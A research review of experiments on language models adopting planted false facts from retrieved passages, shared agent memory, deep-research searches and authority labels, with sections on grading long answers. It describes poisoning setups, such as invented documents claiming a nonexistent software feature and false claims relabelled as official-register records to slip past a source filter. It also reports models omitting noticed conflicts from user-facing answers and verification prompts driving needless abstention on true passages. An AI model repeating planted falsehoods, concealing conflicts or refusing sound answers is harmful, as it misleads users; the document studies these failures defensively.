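*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested what happens when the instruction does mention trustworthiness. For each of 3,629 questions about dated world events, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. One supported the true answer, another supported a planted false value, and the third did not contain the answer. The passages read like news reports but name no source. Each tested model also answered every question without a passage, so the researchers could tell which facts it already knew.

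The main reference prompt, Baseline, tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, when the two conflict, to give the answer it believes is correct. The Verify prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to think step by step, and to abstain if the passage fails the check. It also makes the passage the primary basis for the answer and allows the model to use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions and unsupported claims.

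For example, one question asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. With no passage, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra. When given a passage with the false answer Julian Castro, it still named Becerra under Baseline but named Castro under Verify.

The next table covers 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the five models' knowledge cutoffs. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff.

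| Model | Adoption with a false passage: Baseline | Adoption with a false passage: Verify | Accuracy with a true passage: Baseline | Accuracy with a true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

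Verify made every model worse on both measures. Adoption rose most for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, which had resisted most planted values under Baseline, and the rise was concentrated on facts the models knew. For GPT-5.1, adoption rose by 37.3 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly without a passage and by 13.9 points on the rest. Of its 599 new adoptions, 552 replaced an answer that had been correct under Baseline. For DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini, adoption barely changed on the questions they had failed, partly because they already adopted more than 90% of the planted values there.

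With true passages, models usually failed by abstaining. GPT-5.1 lost 550 answers that had been correct under Baseline, 536 of them to abstention. The two failures sometimes affected the same question. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 had answered 958 questions correctly whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it repeated the planted value on 186 of these when the passage was false and abstained on the same 186 when it was true. For o4-mini, this happened on 195 of 877 questions. One of them was about the caucus that Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in the US Congress in 2021. The model abstained when the passage correctly called it the America First Caucus, and repeated "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that false name.

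A single change in how much the model trusts passages would not produce this pattern, because more trust should have preserved the correct answers from true passages and less trust should have made the model adopt fewer false answers. The wording of the passages may explain part of the pattern. On events after the knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.1 could answer only 4.6% of questions unaided, so it depended almost entirely on the passage. Under Verify, it gave the passage's answer 91.2% of the time when the passage was false and 78.0% of the time when it was true. The automated screening confirmed that a true passage contained the answer's wording, but not that it clearly answered the question. One likely reason for the gap is that Gemini stated the planted values more plainly than the true ones, so a sufficiency check would accept the explicit false passage and reject the vaguer true one.

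The wording of the Verify prompt fits that possibility. It mentions trustworthiness, but the steps it lists check whether the passage is relevant, contains enough evidence and is consistent with itself. A coherent falsehood passes all of these checks. Lai and Huang also asked o4-mini to explain its answers in 31 cases about events after the cutoff. It had answered all 31 correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but had switched to the planted value under Verify. In a new prompt, they told it to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed. It adopted the planted value again in 27 cases, and its explanations did not mention the earlier answer or point out a conflict.

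### Separating the check from the priority rule

The Verify prompt changed several things at once, so Lai and Huang ran further prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, all after the models' cutoffs. Only o4-mini received all the prompts, and the table lists them with o4-mini's adoption rates.

| Prompt | Instruction | Adoption by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use both sources; in a conflict, give the answer you believe is correct | 82.3% |
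| Context only | Use nothing except the passage | 96.6% |
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage; use your own knowledge if it lacks the answer | 97.3% |
| Verify | Check the passage and treat it as the primary basis, or abstain | 95.6% |
| Brief | Answer from the passage if it is reliable and sufficient; otherwise use your own knowledge or abstain | 89.5% |
| CoT-Extended | Assess the passage in steps, then choose between it, your own knowledge and abstention | 93.0% |
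| Soft | Weigh both sources; prefer your own knowledge if the passage may be wrong | 69.0% |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Decide on an answer from your own knowledge first, and keep it if the passage disagrees | 84.1% |
| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may be deliberately misleading; your own knowledge takes precedence | 75.2% |

The researchers compared Baseline, Passage-first, Verify and Soft on five models. Passage-first, which contains a priority rule but no check, raised adoption in all five, to between 96.7% and 97.5%. Every model received the same false passages, so the instruction must account for the increase. Adoption was lower under Verify than under Passage-first in all five models. For Llama 4 Maverick it fell by 17.5 points, to well below Baseline. For o4-mini it fell by only 1.8 points, too little to offset the 15.1-point rise from the priority rule, so adoption stayed above Baseline.

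Across all 1,802 questions about events after the cutoffs, Verify increased adoption only in o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed and still adopted more than 91% of the planted values. Adoption fell in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers could not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the older events. On the newer events, the models had few correct answers of their own for the priority rule to override, so it could do less harm.

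Where models repeated the planted value less often, they abstained instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped repeating it in 247 cases and abstained in 243 of them. But all six models lost more accuracy on true passages than they gained in resistance to false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of repeating the false value fell by 10.7 points and its accuracy on true passages by 15.6. For DeepSeek-V3, the drops were 4.4 and 19.3 points. The check made these models more reluctant to answer but no better at telling false passages from true ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports similar indiscriminate scepticism from verification prompts when models weigh several sources.

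The comparison suggests that the priority rule mainly drives adoption and the check mainly drives abstention, but it does not fully isolate either effect because the prompts differ in other ways. When the passage lacks an answer, the model is supposed to use its own knowledge under Passage-first but abstain under Verify. Some abstentions may come from losing that fallback rather than from the check. The results for Brief and CoT-Extended also complicate the claim that the priority rule drives adoption. Both prompts raised o4-mini's adoption above Baseline, although neither explicitly gives the passage priority in a conflict. Asking a model to assess a passage and answer from it if it seems sound may be enough to give the passage priority in practice.

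#### Giving the model's knowledge priority

Lai and Huang tested whether reversing the priority rule would reduce adoption, using the Adversarial-Aware prompt on the older events. GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with the planted value under Verify, and it recovered 546 of them under the new prompt. o4-mini recovered 611 of 707, and recovery rates across the five models ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline. GPT-5.1 also answered 184 of its 186 doubly failed questions correctly when given both passages. The models still had access to the true answers under Verify, since a different instruction recovered most of them.

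On questions that GPT-5.1 could answer unaided, the prompt reduced adoption of the planted value from 33.1% under Baseline to 12.9%. On the others, it reduced adoption from 76.4% to 54.1%. For events after the cutoff, o4-mini's adoption remained at 75.2%, and its accuracy with true passages was 2.5 points below Baseline. Giving the model's own knowledge priority helps most when the model has the relevant knowledge. It would do little for obscure facts, such as the opening date of a small-town pool, and it could do harm when a passage correctly reports that something has changed since training.

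The exact instruction matters too. Knowledge-Anchor also tells the model to keep its own answer in a conflict, but o4-mini adopted slightly more planted values with it than under Baseline. Soft produced the lowest adoption, but the researchers did not test it with true passages, so it is unknown whether it also makes the model reject those. A sceptical prompt may not protect a weaker model. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the prompt told Qwen2.5-14B to prioritise the correct answer and treat misleading context with scepticism. Its accuracy still fell from 91.5% without context to 42.0% with a false passage on one set of questions, and from 92.8% to 36.0% on another.

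FutureBench's measurements also have limitations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and then judged the answers. GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, was the second judge and agreed with it on 92.0% of a balanced sample of 200 responses and 99.4% of a further 6,314. No person checked the labels. The judges' disagreements are too few to explain the increases of 32 points for GPT-5.1 and 53 points for o4-mini, but differences of one or two points are less certain. The passages don't name their sources, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would trust the council more than a forum. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

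### Tests on newer models

Zhou and colleagues compared two instructions, and their comparison tests the priority rule on newer systems. Their false passage differed from the original in one assertion. The table shows how often the false passage misled the systems on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false answer in the passage.

| Model | Adoption when documents take priority | Adoption when the model may prefer its own knowledge |
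|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |

These rates are far below those in FutureBench, but the two sets of questions and passages differ too much to attribute the gap to better models. The effect of the instruction is more comparable, because it raised adoption in every model the researchers tested. Six people checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88.1% met all the criteria for a clear and fluent falsehood. The effect was slightly larger on those passages. It also persisted when the instructions were reworded in two ways, so a quirk of phrasing is unlikely to explain it.

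In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues found no clear evidence that a rule favouring documents helps models correct their own mistakes, a benefit that could have justified the rule. Putting the documents first raised adoption of planted values by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not reliably increase correct answers from true passages on questions that the models had failed without documents.

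Newer models sometimes detect conflicts between a document and what they learned in training. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 pointed out such conflicts more often than the other four models they tested. In all five, answers that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep the model's own view. The models mentioned conflicts least often for the set of documents that misled them most. Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

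None of this helps when the model has never learned the fact. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied that case with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item by choosing one of three codes or "ABSTAIN", which the prompt defined as the right response when the context gave too little basis for choosing. The experiment is a small version of GRAB-RAG's comparison between missing and false evidence, with a much stronger model.

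When no message contained a code for the item, Opus 5 abstained in all 36 trials. When a record returned by a search tool contained a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In another version, the prompt included advance notice of the records and an instruction to inspect them. Opus 5 then adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came as ordinary text. But when the assistant itself had asserted the code in an earlier message, the model abstained in all 34 trials that could be scored. Something about the records, or about the instruction to consult them, led the model to treat them as a sufficient basis for an answer.

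Bronder also tried a record with extra fields that marked its content as unchecked and warned that retrieval is not verification. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. Correct answers from true records fell much more, from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12, mostly because the model abstained. The samples are small and the order of the fields also changed, but the result resembles the effect of Verify on several models in FutureBench, which abstained more but were no better at separating true from false.

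The codes were arbitrary, so Opus 5 could not tell that a record was wrong. Bronder therefore suggests that adopting the false code in this task may be "competent task compliance" rather than gullibility. In an earlier run, the model had a tool that looked up the item in a reliable source. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, including the 96 in which the prompt contained a false code. The wording about abstention also differed between the runs, so comparing them does not isolate the tool's effect. Using the tool carried no penalty, and its results were always correct.

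## Experiments with a true source beside the false one

If the prompt contains only the forum post about the Mill Lane pool, a model can do little except repeat 21 March or decline to commit. If the prompt also contains the council's notice, the model can choose between the dates, give both, abstain because they conflict, or describe the pool without mentioning a date. It no longer needs to have learned the answer in training, because the notice supplies it, but it does need a reason to prefer one document over the other.

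Few experiments record all of these outcomes separately. Most require a single value or a verdict, so the model has little opportunity to leave the fact out, and several count abstentions together with false answers.

### A false entry in a shared memory

Li and colleagues compared contested and uncontested falsehoods in their tests of shared memory. In each test, six agents built up the memory over six rounds, and the same model ran the agents and answered from the memory. The scenarios were fictional, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The table combines the results for three small open models and Claude Opus 5, and for the different policies on which claims to admit.

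| Contents of the store | Questions asked | Answers giving only the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing admitted | 1,551 | 0% |
| One false entry, no true entry | 553 | 98% |
| One false entry, true value also present | 160 | 15% |
| Three or more false entries, no true entry | 57 | 89% |
| Three or more false entries, true value also present | 24 | 42% |

The four models abstained every time the store was empty. When it held one false entry and nothing that contradicted it, each model repeated the false value 97% to 99% of the time. The single-passage experiments showed the same pattern.

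A true entry made a large difference. Of the 160 answers in that row, 24 gave only the false value, 46 gave both values, and 90 did not mention the false value. So the models did react to a conflict between entries, often by reporting both values. Counting every answer that mentioned the false value as adopting it would have put the adoption rate at 44% instead of 15%.

The models differed much more here than they did with uncontested falsehoods. The false value appeared, alone or with the true one, in 60% of answers from Qwen3.5-9B, 43% from Gemma 3 12B, 33% from Llama 3.1 8B and 16% from Claude Opus 5. But each model read a store that its own agents had filled, so the four were not given the same evidence. When the policy admitted everything, Claude's agents stored 79 true and 12 false entries in these scenarios, while Qwen's stored 20 and 18. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come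 from the larger share of true entries in its store.

A true entry with weaker support might not protect as well as these did. The true and false values appeared together in only one type of scenario, in which two agents received incompatible evidence in the same round and an authoritative source confirmed the true value two rounds later. The true value therefore had better support than the false one by the time the question came in the sixth round.

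The return to 42% with three or more false entries suggests that repetition can weaken this protection, but the evidence is limited. The 42% is 10 of 24 answers, and none of the eight answers with exactly two false entries gave only the false value. Llama's agents wrote 170 of the 235 false entries in these scenarios when the policy admitted everything, so most of the 24 cases probably came from Llama.

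### True and false passages in one prompt

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the proportion of false passages. The study used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages and an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that each model lost.

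| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the loss occurred even when no passage was false. Yigit-Sert collected the true passages from Wikipedia with an automatic search and cut each to its first three or four sentences, so some may not have contained the answer. When a false passage replaced one of them, GPT-4o lost only three more answers out of 74. This small effect would fit with true passages protecting against a false one, but it is weak evidence if the true passages often didn't state the fact.

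The study counted an answer as wrong if it contradicted the correct answer or failed to state it, so repeating the false value, abstaining and leaving the fact out all counted as errors. Another measure shows that the mix of these errors changed. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer as 0 for hedged or uncertain, 1 for neutral and 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.61 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, and at least 60% of them must have been hedged or uncertain. With three false passages, most were definite. With one false passage out of three, the average was already 1.17 points higher than with clean passages, although the number of errors had barely changed. The false passage may have made hesitant errors confident more often than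 it caused new errors.

Health questions offer a more realistic mixture of true and false sources, because people have written both good and bad advice about them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used 49 questions about treatments and web documents that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They added adversarial documents written by language models. The next table shows how often two models gave the medically correct answer to neutrally worded versions of the 27 questions that did not concern COVID-19.

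| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| One helpful document | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| One harmful document | 37.7% | 43.4% |

The wording of the question also mattered. With a harmful document, GPT-4.1's figure rose from 37.7% to 50.9% when the user's question leaned towards the correct view.

Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document and one harmful or adversarial document, in both orders. They also gave it pools of ten extracts, split eight to two in either direction. They concluded that adversarial documents do substantial damage but that a model can remain accurate when helpful evidence is also present. This agrees with the result from shared memory, here on real questions from people. The study scored only which side an answer took, so it does not show how often the model presented both views or avoided the question.

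### False documents in a longer investigation

A deep-research system plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report. This gives it many chances to find evidence against a planted claim, but also to copy the claim into its notes and lose track of the source.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested such systems on 100 research tasks. For each task, a language model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents recommended a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian and claimed that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The researchers checked every false conclusion against authoritative records, then mixed the documents into ordinary web search results.

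The experiments used two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it mentioned, quoted or refuted it.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion when no document was planted, but 54.7% did when one was. With two to five planted documents, the rate was between 58.3% and 61.0%, with no steady rise, so an attacker would have gained little against these systems by planting further copies. For Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system also tested, however, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, and then levelled off.

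These rates are far higher than the 15% in shared memory, although the systems could search the live web. One reason may be that the web often contains nothing that contradicts a claim about an invented product. A search for the Gaussian feature would return pages that don't mention it, and a system has to treat that absence as a warning. The systems could find a true source, but it did not necessarily contain a true value to compare with the false one.

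Adoption also depended on when the documents appeared. It was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them after the last search, just before the system wrote its report. A document's position in a list of results made almost no difference. Later searches apparently give a system the chance to displace a falsehood, but when no searches remain, the system rarely rejects the falsehood while writing.

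Some of the protection comes from never seeing the document. Zhu and colleagues separated the two causes with a simple product:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the system retrieved a planted document × share of those tasks in which the report adopted its conclusion

WebThinker running on Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a planted document in 72.0% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all tasks. Running on Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved one in 98.0% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51.0% of those, or 50.0% of all tasks. The overall rates were similar, but with Qwen the system was much less likely to adopt a false conclusion after retrieving it. Across all six combinations of system and model, the adoption rate after retrieval ranged from 51.0% to 80.9%.

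#### Institution and format

The researchers attributed the documents to invented institutions of high, medium or low authority and wrote them in four formats. In the first three rows below, every document is formatted as a research paper. In the last four, every document comes from a high-authority institution.

| Planted documents | Open-source systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
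| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source systems, format had a larger effect than authority, with a gap of 23.5 percentage points between papers and posts and 14.8 points between high and low authority. In Gemini, authority had the larger effect, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for format, so neither cue was consistently stronger. The researchers could not alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, which may also have affected how Gemini used them.

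The comparison of authority levels is better controlled than the comparison of formats. The instructions for writing the documents required the same quality at every level of authority, so mainly the institution's name and web address changed. But a social media post is much shorter than a paper and contains less supporting detail, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the difference in detail.

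#### Able to check, but not checking

Before the main experiment, five models with access to search examined each planted document, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The five included the three models that later ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. These three could therefore identify the documents as misleading when asked to, yet they often endorsed the documents' conclusions when writing a report. Their detection record is perfect only because of how the documents were selected, so it doesn't show how well they would catch falsehoods in general. It does make an inability to recognize the documents as misleading an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

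Instructing DeerFlow to verify every claim that affected the conclusion reduced adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The instruction evidently helped, but it did not ensure that the system checked claims well. The figures count a report as non-adoption whether it refuted the false conclusion, left the matter out, or was written without the system encountering the document.

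### What labels of authority do

A source-priority rule works only if the model can tell which source deserves priority. Two studies from September 2026 tested how models respond to source labels. Neither placed a true document beside the false claim, so the models weighed the label only against their own answers.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model first answered without a hint. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a wrong option. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to that option.

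| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude gave more weight to a source with a better record. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the number given for a source's record, and Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong as readily as one that was usually right.

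It is tempting to read the lowest numbers as the best performance, but that isn't always so. Suppose a question has ten options and a source with reliability r spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. When it names option X, the odds of X against the model's first answer should be multiplied by

r ÷ ((1 − r) ÷ 9)

This factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one that is right 50% of the time, and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. In the last case, a rational reader would switch unless the first answer had seemed more than 81 times as likely as X. Without hints, the four models answered 43% to 59% of the questions correctly, so a source that is right 90% of the time would have been more reliable than any of them. Gemma's 58.6% may therefore be reasonable, but Qwen's 27.3% for a source that is right 20% of the time is hard to defend.

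A source's title alone also influenced the models. When the sentence attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert", models switched from correct answers 41.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% when it attributed the option to most people who had seen the question. The expert label had the strongest effect in all four models, with switch rates ranging from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma. When the sentence attributed the right option to the expert, models chose it 84.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% after an irrelevant sentence. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning or abstaining. The researchers did not report how often an irrelevant sentence led models to the same wrong option, so rates of one or two percent may be noise.

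Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical exam questions. In one version, the sentence presented a wrong option as the correct answer and attributed this claim to a clinical guideline, to the patient or to nobody. When the claim was attributed to a guideline, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than without the sentence. The increase was 53 points when no source was given and only 4 points when the source was the patient. Two open models were also influenced much less when the source was the patient.

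The size of these gaps should be treated with some caution. The benchmark had already assigned a type of source to each question, so the three groups contain different questions. Patients also do not normally know the answers to exam questions, so discounting a sentence such as "The patient states that the correct answer is A" may take less judgement than discounting a patient's mistaken account of a symptom.

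The researchers also tried a fabricated clinical claim that supported the same wrong option. In all three models, the bare assertion was more effective than the claim:

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

One possible reason is that a model can check a clinical claim against its medical knowledge, while "The correct answer is D" offers no medical content and looks like an answer key. Chance does not explain the result. When Linzmayer and Elhadad asked the smallest model 444 questions again with no added sentence, 5.2% of its new answers moved from the correct option to that wrong one, compared with 86.0% when they added the bare assertion.

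Readers would often have seen no sign of the added sentence in the answer. On a subset of 1,153 questions with unattributed sentences, GPT-5.4's visible answer did not mention the bare assertion 87% of the time and the fabricated claim 52% of the time. The open models mentioned the added sentence much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

#### Labels that anyone can write

In one of the policies Li and colleagues tested, software outside the model admitted a claim to memory only if a recent authoritative source supported it and nothing visible contradicted it. This source-priority rule relied on labels that an attacker can set. It kept adoption between 6% and 9%, and the answering model still gave the true value in 58% to 65% of the scenarios that had one.

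In a further test, an agent received a false claim together with a reworded copy of it. The agent never adopted the claim when the copy was labeled as ordinary web text, because the rule blocked it, but adopted it in 70% of cases when the copy was labeled as a document from an official register. The rule relied on the label, and nothing in the system checked whether the label was accurate.

Counting independent sources makes mistakes less likely, but it has a different weakness, because two separate sources can make the same mistake. The researchers gave one policy perfect information about which documents were copies of others, and it rejected every copied falsehood. But when a second source had independently made the same false claim, the policy accepted the claim 95% of the time.

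### When repeating the false value is reasonable

Bronder objected, about the invented colour codes, that a model repeating a false value may be following instructions competently when nothing shows the value to be false. This objection affects how to interpret many of these results. Claude Opus 5 followed true records more often than false ones, but it had no way to tell them apart, so the difference can only be chance.

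Bronder also notes that the prompt told the model to retrieve the record, so using it was the most direct way to complete the task. An assistant that refused every record it could not confirm would be useless for most private and local facts.

The objection applies fully to the uncontested entries in shared memory, where the model had to answer from a store of fictional facts and the only relevant entry was false. The rate of 97% to 99% measures how much damage a false entry does once it is in the store, but it is weak evidence about the model's judgement.

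The objection does not apply to an experiment if the model has access to evidence against the planted value and its instructions leave it free to act on that evidence. The contested entries in shared memory meet both conditions. Even a model that could not tell which entry was true could have named both or abstained, so following instructions does not excuse an answer that gives only the false value. The 15% is therefore a better measure of faulty judgement than the 98%.

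The deep-research experiment also avoids this problem, and on a larger scale. The systems could search for evidence, every false conclusion could be checked, and the underlying models had recognised the documents as misleading. A user who requests a research report expects the system to assess its sources, so a system that endorses whatever it retrieves has not done the task competently. Bronder's own test with a lookup tool also supports this, since Opus 5 adopted no false codes when it could check them against a reliable source.

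The mixed-retrieval study has a suitable design because it prompted the model for the most reliable information and its loss rates cover only questions the model had answered correctly unaided. Its weaknesses are the clean passages and the combined error class. In the health study, GPT-4.1 also answered most questions correctly without documents, so a harmful document usually had to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

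Labelling the sources only partly settles whether a model is wrong to follow the false one. A model that abandons a correct answer for a source described as 20% reliable does so even though the label gives it a reason not to. But a model that defers to an expert, a guideline or a source described as 90% reliable may be behaving sensibly given what it has been told, and Ravikiran and Vohra say their results do not show such deference to be irrational.

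For facts that no model could know from memory, a stricter test would put the council's notice and the forum post in the same prompt and swap the dates they give in half the trials. A model that judges by source would follow the notice in both versions. A model that favours the later date, or whichever document comes last, would follow the notice in only some trials. Because the prompt would also contain the notice, repeating the forum's date could not be mistaken for merely following the prompt.

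## Long answers in which the correct fact is missing

Omission is rare when a question asks for a single value. If a resident asks only when the pool opens, a reply without a date is either an abstention or an obvious failure to answer, and any grader will mark it down. Most of the experiments described so far therefore recorded few omissions. A report on the new pool might contain a dozen facts and still lack the opening date. An agent that searches and takes notes over many steps may also omit the date because it never opens the right page, drops the date from its notes, or runs out of steps before it answers.

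Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to check a model's answers about their own papers. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model gave the place and year of the testing and reported that 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which had taught the engineers most of what they knew about improving the array. The example involved no planted falsehood. A reader who had never heard of the main test could not have identified the omission.

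### What ConflictScore measures

Many automatic graders of long answers check the claims that an answer makes. Some count a claim as supported if any document backs it, even if another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, adapted this method to documents that disagree. Their measure has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
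2. It compares each claim with each document and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
3. Two scores summarise these labels.

CS-C = claims that one document supports and another contradicts ÷ all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of (contradicting documents ÷ supporting and contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better because the researchers want answers to acknowledge disagreement. Suppose the council's notice gives the date and the facilities, while the forum post gives only a date.

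| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "The pool opens on 14 March. It has six lanes and a café." | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "The pool opens on 21 March. It has six lanes and a café." | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "The new pool has six lanes, a café and step-free changing rooms." | 0 | 0 |

The true and false dates get the same scores because ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The answer with no date gets a perfect score because ConflictScore grades only the claims in an answer and so can't detect missing facts.

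The researchers used it to grade reports by three models. For each of 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, a model received passages from both sides and wrote three paragraphs. The "balanced" prompt told the model to hedge and acknowledge possible conflicts. A stricter version also told it to attribute information to sources and avoid definitive claims unless the sources agreed. The table gives the average CS-C.

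| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims conflicted with some document under every prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to how the software splits claims. If it keeps "The council gives 14 March, while a forum post gives 21 March" as one claim, each document supports part of it and there is no conflict. If it splits the sentence in two, each half may conflict with the document that gives the other date. The small improvements are also ambiguous, since a report can lower its score either by hedging a disputed point or by leaving it out. These were disputes of opinion, so the results are weak evidence of how models write when one of the documents contains a planted value.

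### Lists of required facts

To detect an omission, a grader needs a list of facts that the answer should contain. According to *NuggetIndex* (2026), this method began in the question-answering tracks of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. The items on the list are known as nuggets, and *Insider Knowledge* (2026) gives the basic formula:

nugget recall = required facts that the answer covers ÷ all required facts

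Some versions add finer distinctions. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes software that labels each fact as "vital" or "okay" to include, then judges whether the answer supports it fully, partially or not at all. "The pool opens in March" might count as partial support. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a framework that measures recall and checks whether each factual sentence cites a document properly.

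Suppose a report on the pool should state five facts: the opening date, the number of lanes, the café, the changing rooms and the ticket price.

| Report | Facts covered | Recall | Asserts 21 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the date | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| Gives the date as 21 March | 4 of 5 | 80% | Yes |
| Gives 14 March but leaves out the price | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| Gives all five and warns that a forum post has the wrong date | 5 of 5 | 100% | No |

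The first three reports get the same score on recall alone. The last column gives the adoption count, which recall leaves out. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) offers a convenient way to add it, because its lists include "avoid" nuggets, which lower an answer's score if they appear in it. The planted date could be an "avoid" nugget, provided the grader counts it only when the answer asserts it.

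The first and third reports still tie, so an experiment also needs to record the disputed fact separately. For example, suppose a model writes 100 reports with both pool documents in the prompt. If 60 state the true date, 15 assert the planted one, 5 openly decline to give a date and none gives any other date, the other 20 omit the date. Average recall over all five facts could be high or low for these reports, depending on how often they mention the café.

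F1, a standard measure of factuality in long answers, does not make this separation. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) falsified half or all of the 20 passages behind each answer and scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Recall here is the number of correct claims relative to a target number, not the share of a list of particular facts that the answer includes, so an answer can leave out the opening date and add a true sentence about parking without lowering its score.

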